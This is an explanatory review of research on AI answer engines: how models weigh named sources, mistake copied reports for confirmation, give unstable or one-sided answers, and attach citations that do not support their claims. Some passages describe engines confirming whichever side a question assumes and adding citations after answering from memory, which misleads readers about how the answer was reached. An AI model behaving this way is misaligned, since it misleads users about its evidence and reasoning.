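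### Whose word a model takes

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether the name of a source affects which claim a model accepts. The study used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 7,440 pairs of contradictory facts about invented people, buildings and companies, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Each fact appeared in a small table headed with the name of an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media account. The model had to choose between answers A and B. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models often favour an answer because of its position.

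They recorded the probability that a model gave to answer A when neither table had a source, and again when both did. Their measure of source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives 1986 a probability of 0.55 when the tables have no sources. The probability rises to 0.80 when a newspaper's name appears above 1986 and a social media account's above 1987. "Source preference" means only this shift in probability, which here is 25 percentage points in favour of the newspaper. Subtracting 0.55 removes any leaning the model already had towards one of the years.

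All 13 models favoured facts with a source over facts without one. Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with private people and social media accounts at the bottom. Eleven models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both private people and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

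This order is a reasonable rule of thumb, and it would rank the Gleaner above a travel blog on the museum's opening date. But a model that gave official bodies the same advantage as government agencies might rank the museum's own website above the newspaper and answer 1987.

A model's answers about which sources it trusts do not reliably predict which ones it will favor. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers usually matched the order of preference in the models' choices between facts, and the preference was stronger. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, the stated preference was the opposite.

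Schuster and colleagues also repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". This was the only justified answer when the tables contradicted each other and neither had a source, but most models still favored one of the tables. Eight of the 13 models gave "Can't be answered" an average probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half. Adding sources made little difference for most models.

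Earlier research had mostly studied the content of the evidence. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan and colleagues, 2024) examined the relevance and style of texts but not who had published them. Other studies from those years, reviewed by Schuster and colleagues, found that models favoured passages that were more relevant to the question, agreed with what the models had learned in training, or were written by a language model. None of these traits is a good test of whether a factual claim, such as a museum's opening in 1986, is true.

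What a model learned in training affects how it uses the web pages it reads. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt a wrong answer from an outside source more often when they already find that answer plausible. So if the miscounted date was common in a model's training data, a page giving 1987 could have an advantage over the Gleaner. The paper also found that a text's claimed source changes its influence even when nothing confirms the claim, which helps anyone planting false pages.

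*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) checked whether models could ignore untrustworthy material they were given, and none did so consistently. Models that reason before answering tended to score higher, but larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. Even the best commercial model hallucinated, in the researchers' term, up to 70% of the time.

### One source counted three times

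The models favoured better sources, but repetition could override that preference. Schuster and colleagues again set one government agency against social media. When two different accounts made the social media claim in separate tables, all 13 models switched to it, and the source preference shifted by 33.9 points on average. When the same account made the claim twice, the shift was 30.0 points. When both accounts were named above a single table, so that the claim appeared only once, the shift was 6.2 points and the models stayed with the government agency. The models responded mostly to how often the claim appeared, and much less to how many sources it had.

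Agreement between sources is worth something if the sources are independent. Suppose that each source is right 70% of the time and that there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start. If k independent sources all give the same answer, the probability that it is right is

0.7ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ)

If each source is right 70% of the time, the probability that a claim is true is 70% with one source and 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%, with three independent sources that agree. But if the second and third sources copied the first, the probability stays at 70%. A model that counts the copies as separate sources would overestimate the probability by about 23 percentage points.

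Counting copies as separate sources can also change which answer an engine chooses. Suppose a newspaper that is right 90% of the time gives 1986, and three web pages that are each right 70% of the time give 1987. If all four are independent, 1987 is more likely to be correct, with a probability of 59%. If the three pages are copies of one another, 1986 is more likely, with a probability of 79%. An engine that doesn't notice the copying could choose the wrong year even if it judges the reliability of every page correctly.

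Many sources are only partly independent. Two travel writers might rely on the same guidebook, but one might also have visited the museum. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide when each report is right 65% of the time. The last column below converts their figures into the probability that the answer is right, again starting from two equally likely answers.

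| Correlation between the reports' errors | Number of independent reports they are worth | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the value of the extra reports. At 0.3, three reports are worth less than two independent ones.

Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found near-identical articles at other outlets for 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. They consider this a lower bound, because the sample left out many of the matching articles. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by repeated page text such as login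 notices.

Metales and colleagues then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, each in one or more short news reports. No report contradicted the claim, so the test measures how easily repetition persuades a model, not how it chooses between conflicting reports. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model accepted.

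| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

The two small open models accepted far more claims after seeing copies, and the note didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so copies could hardly raise its rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most careful. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which could be due to chance, and fell to zero with the note. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, and still accepted 36% when a note explained that the three reports were rewrites of one story.

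Rewriting matters for the museum because the pages that suggest 1987 share a phrase about the six years but otherwise differ. Software can search for a shared phrase, but copy detectors usually compare whole passages. The detector that Metales and colleagues used found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. As more people use language models to write web pages, this kind of copying may become more common and harder to detect.

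A model can also recognise that two documents have the same origin but still treat them as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, and asked which of two other papers came from an independent trial. The model correctly chose the paper on another trial, ARISE, all ten times. In separate conversations, they asked it to combine the main report with a later analysis of STRIVE, and it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration all five times.

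The same thing happened with trials of an asthma drug and a kidney drug. In two further cases, GPT-5.5 made the mistake four times in five, but not once when told to group papers by trial. Five cases are too few to show how often the mistake occurs, but it matters in medicine, where a single trial can produce several papers. An engine asked about a drug could report that two studies agree when there was only one.

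### Whether engines can learn to discount copies

One possible remedy is to train models to ignore repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. They also added an instruction to consider how credible the sources were. Before training, repeating an unsourced claim moved the model 45.9 points away from a government agency's claim, and afterwards it moved the model 9.6 points. But the training also reduced the model's ordinary preference for the government agency over no source from 29.6 points to 21.5. Instructing models not to let repetition influence them, without training them, had also helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources.

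An engine could instead remove the copies before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and kept one report from each group of suspected copies. With plain copies, the share of false claims that Phi-4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9%. With rewrites that added invented details, it fell only to 34%. To catch reworded articles, the filter needed a second detector that checked whether a later report named any people, places or organisations missing from the earlier one. The filter also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for Phi-4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

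Some newer models can weigh related sources very accurately if the prompt states how the sources are related. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on small puzzles with two sources and three reports from each. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how closely their errors were linked. When the errors were independent, both models' answers almost exactly matched the correct probabilities. The researchers then told the models to count each source only once, a common remedy for copied reports. Both models followed this rule, and their answers moved roughly 20 percentage points away from the correct ones because the rule discarded reports that contained real evidence.

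The same instruction helped a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, when the reports were exact copies and harmed it when they were independent. An engine therefore can't rely on one fixed rule and needs information about how much its pages depend on each other. The prompts in this experiment included that information, but web pages rarely do. None of the pages about the museum gives a source for the year.

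### Which pages live engines draw on

A live engine starts choosing between sources before its language model reads anything, when it decides which pages to fetch. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google on 7 and 8 December 2025 and compared the links under AI Overviews with the ordinary results. Each list had about nine pages, and on average the two shared roughly three, or 18% of the pages that appeared in either. The overviews' sources overlapped even less with those used by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google also makes.

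*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for 4,706 queries from the summer of 2025. More than half of the websites that an average AI Overview drew on were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% from the top 100.

Grossman and colleagues also found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to cite popular websites and government or educational institutions. They asked what each current member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. The share of answers citing congress.gov, the legislature's official website, was 47 percentage points lower for AI Overviews than for ordinary search. AI Overviews cited more articles from the New York Times, Politico and the Associated Press.

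*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of each cited page ended up in the answer. It compared Google with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 11,000 old Google queries. Government sites received a similar share of citations from ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and GPT-4o mini with web search. But both AI systems' answers reflected the content of government pages less than that of the other pages they cited, by about four percentage points. Wikipedia and long pages had more influence than average. In AI Overviews, pages from social media and forums had 22 points less, so a link to Reddit under an overview doesn't mean that the answer draws much on it.

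Government sources came first in the laboratory but not in this audit. The findings don't contradict each other, because Huang and colleagues didn't select questions on which sources conflicted. An engine might use little of a government page because the page is hard to summarise, yet still favour it over a blog when the two disagree. But the audit shows that a model's preference for official sources may have little effect if the engine fetches few of them or takes little from them.

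### Answers that change within minutes

An engine with a settled method for choosing between sources should give the same answer to the same question a few minutes later. Kirsten and colleagues tested this with questions that allowed only "yes", "no" or a mixed answer. When they asked Google whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, the AI Overview answered no. Five minutes later it answered yes, and it answered yes again a day later.

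Google's AI Overviews gave a different answer five minutes later on 17% of the questions in one round of tests and 11% in another. For Perplexity's Sonar, the figure was 27% in both rounds. Answers still changed after randomness was turned off in the models that allowed it. The share of answers that reversed is smaller, because some changes were only between a plain answer and a mixed one, and others may be errors by the language model that classified the answers. Still, facts such as Soria's location do not change in five minutes, and a reader who asked once would not have known that the answer was unstable.

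Kirsten and colleagues labelled each of the top ten ordinary search results for these questions as "yes", "no" or mixed, based on its title and description. All ten results had the same label for only 16% of the questions, while the answer engines gave mixed answers to 26%. Where the engines didn't give a mixed answer, many of the differences between results may be small, but a list of links would have shown them.

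Ordinary search results are more stable than the sources of AI answers, though they also vary. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same moment, the two lists of ordinary results overlapped by 78%, compared with 66% for the sources of AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini's. Trivial changes to a query, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or removing a question mark, also altered the overviews' sources considerably more than the ordinary results. When the sources changed, the text usually changed too, so two people who phrase the same question slightly differently may get answers based on different evidence.

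Google can give inconsistent answers on a single results page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, run in April 2025. In 322 of them, Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, the older kind of answer box. The two were inconsistent in about a third of these cases, including on how long baby acne lasts and whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese.

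Direct opposites, such as "safe" and "unsafe", made up only 1.8% of pairs, or about six. Pairs that gave different numbers were much more common, at 18.7%. The remaining inconsistencies, at 11.8%, included differences in how serious a risk was or which conditions applied. A parent might not care whether something lasts three months or four, but a missing condition on what is safe to eat could matter a great deal. Nothing on the page explained why the two answers differed. The layout was clumsy, but it let readers see a disagreement that either answer alone would have hidden.

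Hu and colleagues also found, in the code of results pages, 157 overviews that Google had generated but not shown. When the page had a featured snippet, 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Google may be withholding some answers because they conflict with other sources, although it doesn't list disagreement as a reason for doing so. But the hidden overviews were also more often irrelevant, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, so Google may have hidden them for those reasons instead.

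### One-sided answers and false debates

An answer to a contested question can present one side or several. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to several engines and reported the results as of 27 August 2025. They called an answer one-sided if it didn't include statements both for and against the position in the question. This test is easy to pass, since one opposing sentence is enough. They called an answer overconfident if it was one-sided and a language model gave its tone the highest of five confidence ratings.

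Perplexity did worst among the ordinary search modes. It gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the questions, and its tone was nearly always very confident. The table shows results for GPT-5's web search and for five "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report.

| Engine and mode | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
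| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Reading more pages did not make the engines present both sides, though the deep research modes sounded less confident. Microsoft's Copilot was the most one-sided but never overconfident, so a cautious tone does not mean that an answer covers both sides.

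The wording of the questions explains some of this. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer that lists reasons does what the person asked, even if it leaves out the counterarguments. But when Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's deep research mode about the same debate from opposite sides, it supported whichever side the question assumed. A person whose question reflects an opinion they already hold would find that opinion confirmed.

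That problem may not affect every engine or subject. Hu and colleagues asked Google whether various things were safe for babies and pregnant women, then whether they were unsafe, and found no sign that the AI Overviews took their conclusion from the wording. But Google's overviews did take sides on political and social questions. In the December 2025 test, 33.4% of the overviews on debate topics, such as whether armies should use robots, opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of the overviews may have covered the other side further down, where a hurried reader would miss it.

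Engines can also make an answer sound more certain by dropping words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". In the study by Huang and colleagues, such words made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o mini answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched the web, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, but not by as much. The drop in doubtful words may not reflect overconfidence, because a model that has just read a page about the museum has better reason to state the year plainly than one answering from memory. Showing that engines remove doubts expressed in their sources would require comparing the answers with those sources, but Huang and colleagues compared them with answers written without sources.

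*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, an Australian study by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, found the opposite fault in some results from a week of Google searches in January 2026. The searches covered two conspiracy theories. One is the belief that aircraft trails, or "chemtrails", are part of a secret programme to change the weather. The other is the belief that the "15-minute city", an urban planning idea, is a plot to monitor and control residents. The overviews generally rejected both theories, though often in little more than a sentence. But 12.5% of the overviews on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

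The overview also depended on the wording of the search, and "15 minute city segregation" got a noticeably different one from "15-minute cities". Google handled the older chemtrail theory better, perhaps because researchers had criticised its chemtrail results in 2015 and it had lowered the ranking of the problem pages. The ordinary results for searches in believers' language also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

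### From the laboratory to a live engine

Nobody outside the companies knows how far the laboratory results apply to live engines. Schuster and colleagues used open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models chose between two short tables without reasoning first, and the two facts in each pair were equally plausible. The researchers warn that other methods could produce different results. Commercial engines use different models, and the audits of live engines described here predate Gemini 4, which reached Google Search in November 2026. A newer model might be better at spotting copies, as the results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol suggest, but those models had help that a live engine wouldn't get.

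A live engine can also lose one side of a conflict while ranking pages or extracting passages, before its model chooses between sources. A Google spokesperson described the overviews in terms of relevance rather than accuracy, telling The Conversation, the site that first published the Australian researchers' article, that they "aim to match content from the web to the words in your ...".

An error from December 2025 shows how relevance can mislead. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, people were searching for who had won. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, claimed that he had won. Counting sources or preferring newspapers to social media would have prevented this mistake. The AI Overview possibly relied on the satirical post because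 the fight had not happened yet and no other page answered the question.

Google could test whether source names affect its model's answers by repeating Schuster and colleagues' experiment, changing the names of the sources the model receives but not their text. Outsiders can't run this test because they see only the pages an overview links to, not everything the model received.

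## Whether the citations support the answer

Few people open the links under an AI answer. Those who doubt the answer can use the links to check it only if they lead to real pages and those pages contain what the answer states. Researchers have tested both conditions since 2023.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well an engine cites its sources:

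citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Every sentence about the outside world counts as a statement, even "The Pope is Catholic", because readers may differ in what they find obvious.

Suppose an engine writes four sentences about an invented bridge.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Do they support the sentence? | Citations that count |
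|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A newspaper report of the opening; a hotel page that gives no date | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It is 310 metres long and carries trams. | An engineering site that gives the length; a timetable that shows the tram route | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| It cost £2 million. | The tram timetable | No | 0 of 1 |
| It replaced a ferry. | None | No | None to count |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 60%. The engineering site and the timetable each cover only half of the second sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang count such partial citations as support if together they cover the whole sentence and neither does so alone.

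An engine could do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it cited every page on the web after each sentence, it would have high recall and very low precision. If it wrote four sentences and gave one correct citation, it would have 100% precision and 25% recall.

Neither measure tests whether a sentence is true. A claim is grounded if the page cited for it supports it. The sentence about the ferry may be true even though it is ungrounded. The sentence about the opening is grounded, but it would be false if the newspaper were wrong. The wrong year for the Marley museum also had some grounding, because the Wikipedia article the overview linked to gave both 1986 and 1987.

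### The first audit

Liu, Zhang and Liang collected answers to 1,450 queries from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. They paid 34 people to rate the answers and then compare them with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
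|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The raters judged how helpful an answer was before they checked its citations, and they rated YouChat's answers the most helpful even though its citations were the worst. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but a reader clearly couldn't rely on a good impression of an answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang thought copying explained the pattern. Bing Chat stayed close to the wording of its sources, so its citations usually supported what it said, even when the copied text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, it copied statements about biological evolution.

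Average recall was 63.4% for Google queries that have a short answer, but only 44.3% for essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. This is probably because no web page answers an essay question directly, so the engines wrote their own sentences, which no source supported. If so, citations were least dependable on open-ended questions, where a reader might most want to see the evidence.

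### Links to the wrong page, or to no page

All four of these products are now more than three years out of date. In March 2025 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight later products in CJR, titled *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each engine an excerpt, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The engines answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses, and it never declined to answer.

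Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses cited broken or invented addresses. Grok 3 often invented an address even when it had named the right article, so readers couldn't confirm a correct answer by clicking the link. Some engines also linked to copies of an article on sites such as Yahoo News. Readers can check a quotation against a copy, but they could mistake the copy for a second source.

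The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. The test therefore shows that answer engines failed at a task ordinary search handles easily, but it doesn't measure how often they fail on the questions people normally ask. Some of the publishers had also blocked the engines from reading their sites. The researchers didn't expect the engines to identify every article, but expected them to say when they couldn't.

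The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants with ordinary news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 responses they had collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support, missing sources and unverifiable references, so this category is broader than low citation recall.

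Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 18%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed part of its answer to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from the British newspaper the Telegraph that contained none of the information. The answer also left out that the programme was satire.

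Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the broadcaster's journalists marked the answer. They were well placed to notice when an answer distorted their reporting, but their employers are in dispute with AI companies over the use of news content. The request may also have made good sourcing harder, since the best page on a topic could be another publisher's.

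The assistants were improving. In the BBC's results, the share of responses with any significant problem had fallen to 37%, from 51% in its earlier study. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures, although Google had by then replaced the model behind Gemini more than once.

### Claims that no cited page mentions

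Xu and colleagues studied Google's AI Overviews more recently and in more detail. Their trending searches produced 7,583 overviews, of which 7,491 contained checkable claims. A language model divided the text into 98,020 single-fact claims and compared each one with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims.

| Result | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
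|---|---|---|
| The cited pages support the claim | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on the site AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) |
| The cited pages disagree about it | 1.4% | *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's first film as director, is from 2024 (one page gives 2023) |

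The most common failure was omission, where none of the cited pages mentions the claim. These claims are the hardest to check, because a reader could read every cited page, typically eight, and still not know whether the claim was true.

The smallest group is source conflicts that readers can still find through the links. The overview gave 2024 as the release year of *Good Grief*. Netflix's page also gave 2024, but The Hollywood Reporter's gave 2023, perhaps because the film reached cinemas and the streaming service in different years. A reader would have to open both pages to notice the disagreement.

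The real failure rate is probably below 11%. Xu and colleagues couldn't collect text from social media or YouTube, so they counted a claim as unsupported if only a Facebook post or a video supported it. If such pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts caused another error, because the figures on the cited pages had often changed before the researchers saved them. Of the 19 subject categories, health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%.

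Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of an overview's sources and how faithfully the overview represented them, so citing better websites would not by itself make overviews more faithful to their sources.

### More accurate but harder to check

Oumi's tests for the New York Times suggest that overviews can become more accurate while their citations support them less well. Accuracy rose from 85% in the October test of Gemini 2 to 91% in the February test of Gemini 3, but the share of overviews that were correct and ungrounded also rose, from 37% to 56%. Oumi called an overview ungrounded if it made any claim that the linked sources didn't support.

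The Times report in the Miami Herald presents the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers. According to Oumi's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), they are shares of all the answers, right and wrong. They come from only 158 of the 4,326 questions in the accuracy test, because Oumi needed an overview with readable links on both occasions.

| Overviews for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
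|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among correct answers, the ungrounded share rose from about 42% to about 60%. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, though 158 questions selected in this way may not be typical. In a larger set of 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% correct with at least one unsupported claim, and 9% incorrect.

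Webb suggests that models that reason before answering may be more prone to hallucinate. The newer overviews may also have made more claims, which would give them more chances to include one that the links don't support.

Oumi judged an overview correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained. Search Engine Land describes a case in which Google gave the right age for former baseball pitcher Dick Drago when he died, but the wrong date of death. The extra details in a correct answer can therefore be false as well as ungrounded.

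Links are a good safeguard against some of these errors. In the Yo-Yo Ma case, anyone who opened the overview's link could have found him on the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of inductees. The denial that Hulk Hogan had died was harder to check from citations. A claim that there are "no credible reports" covers the whole web, and a page that doesn't mention Hogan's death is no evidence that he is alive. The headline that exposed the error was among the ordinary results, outside the overview.

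### Google's objections and the problem of AI checking AI

Google objected that SimpleQA, the set of questions Oumi used, contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. A Google spokesperson added in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that the study used one AI to grade another.

Errors in the test's official answers could distort the 91% accuracy figure, since Oumi might have marked a correct overview as wrong. They matter much less for grounding, because the checker compares an overview with its links and doesn't need the official answer. Google prefers its own version of SimpleQA, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other.

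The objection that the test questions don't reflect what people search for is stronger. SimpleQA consists of difficult factual questions that few people ask, such as when a cellist entered a hall of fame. Xu and colleagues used searches that were trending at the time and still found at least one unsupported claim in 58.1% of overviews. But trending searches aren't typical either, and more than half of theirs were about sport.

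Both studies used AI to check claims, since checking 98,020 of them by hand would take an enormous amount of work. An AI checker can give useful results if researchers know how often it is wrong. Xu and colleagues had two people review 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 from each of five categories. The reviewers agreed with 98 and found the other two too favorable to Google. The method also missed about one in six of the facts in a sample of overviews, so it never checked them.

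In Oumi's smaller check, a person reviewed 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. With so few overviews, the true error rates could be noticeably higher. Oumi also markets the technology behind its checker. When it published the results, it hadn't released the version it used, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

Outside checkers, human or AI, see only the links. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used other parts of the linked pages, or pages that Google didn't link to. An ungrounded claim is therefore not necessarily invented. The difference hardly matters to a reader who wants to verify the claim, because the page that would confirm it isn't among the links.

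### Why one study found 11% and the other 56%

The two figures describe the same product a few weeks apart, but they measure different things.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi's larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Difficult factual questions |
| Overviews checked | 7,491 | 1,609 |
| Average claims per overview | 13.1 | 3.0 |
| Text used to check each claim | Everything on the cited pages, except social media | Only the passages that the links point to |
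| Unsupported claims | 11% | 33% |
| Overviews with an unsupported claim | 58% | 52% to 61% |

Much of the gap comes from the unit of analysis. The 11% is a share of claims and the 56% a share of whole overviews, and one unsupported claim is enough to make an overview ungrounded. If an overview had 13 claims and each had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance of at least one failure would be

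1 − 0.89¹³ = 0.78

The actual figure of 58% is lower than 78% because unsupported claims tend to occur together in the same overviews. Counted by overview, then, Xu and colleagues' results look almost the same as Oumi's. (The range in the last cell arises because Webb doesn't give the number of incorrect overviews that were fully supported.)

However, the similarity is partly a coincidence. Oumi found unsupported claims in about the same share of overviews, but the overviews it checked contained far fewer claims, and the share of claims that were unsupported was three times as high. The type of question may partly explain this higher share. Many pages cover a trending film or football match, so Google can easily find one that supports a given detail, while an obscure fact may appear on only a few pages.

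The standard of support also differs. Many of Google's links lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi accepted a claim only if those passages supported it. Suppose a link leads to the sentence with the bridge's opening date, and the page gives the cost three paragraphs later. Xu and colleagues would count a claim about the cost as supported, while Oumi would not. Xu and colleagues also accepted the 4.4% of claims that the pages supported only in vaguer terms. Nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the questions and how much from the standard without running both methods on the same overviews.

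Oumi's standard suits a reader who clicks a link and reads the passage it opens, while Xu and colleagues' standard suits someone willing to read every cited page in full. Since most people open one page or none, even Oumi's stricter figure may underestimate how hard it is for an ordinary reader to confirm a whole overview.

### Links that come after the answer

A cited page can support a claim even if the engine didn't use that page to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that document. It calls citations that only match what the model had already learned "post-rationalization".

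Suppose a model learned during training that the invented bridge opened in 1932. The engine retrieves a newspaper that gives 1932 and a page from the local council that gives 1934. The model writes "1932" from memory, then checks the retrieved pages for a match and cites the newspaper. The engine never compared the two sources, and it would have been just as likely to cite a travel blog that gave 1932. But a reader would assume that it had compared them and rated the newspaper as more reliable.

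Some systems are designed to add citations after the text is written. Liu, Zhang and Liang mention a method that takes finished text, retrieves evidence for it, and edits the text to reflect and cite that evidence. Google describes its links as corroboration, which could mean they are chosen either before or after the model writes.

One way to tell the difference is to change the sources and ask again. If the engine still answers 1932 after someone removes the newspaper from the retrieved pages, the newspaper didn't decide the answer. Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reproduced the experiment and argues that the original lacked a necessary control. The rate for commercial engines is unknown.

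Training may do little to discourage models from answering from memory and then adding a suitable link. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* examines three research systems that learn to search the web while they reason. In training, each earns a reward when its final answer matches a reference answer, so it would get the same reward whether it worked the answer out from the page or remembered it. The papers that introduced the three systems report how good the answers are, but not how many citations are faithful.

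This makes no difference to someone who only wants to confirm that the bridge opened in 1932, because the newspaper is good evidence whether or not the model used it. But it matters to anyone judging whether an engine chooses sensibly between conflicting sources. Respectable links under an answer don't show that the engine gave those sources more weight than the ones it left out.

### Perfect citations for one side of a conflict

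An engine can get perfect citation scores while leaving out a disagreement between sources. If it writes "The bridge opened in 1932" and cites only the newspaper, citation recall and citation precision are both 100%. The council's page gives a different date, but it doesn't affect either score because the formulas count only the statements an engine makes and the pages it cites.

The measures can even discourage an engine from citing a conflicting source. Suppose it keeps the sentence but adds a link to the council's page. A reader who opened both links would discover the conflict. But the council's page contradicts the sentence, so only one of the two citations supports it, and precision falls to 50%.

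The engine could avoid this penalty by writing that a newspaper reported the opening in 1932 but the council gives 1934, and citing both. Each page would support half of the sentence, and precision would return to 100%. That answer is much more useful to the reader than "1932" with a single link, but both get the same score. A developer trying only to improve citation scores would have no reason to prefer the fuller answer.

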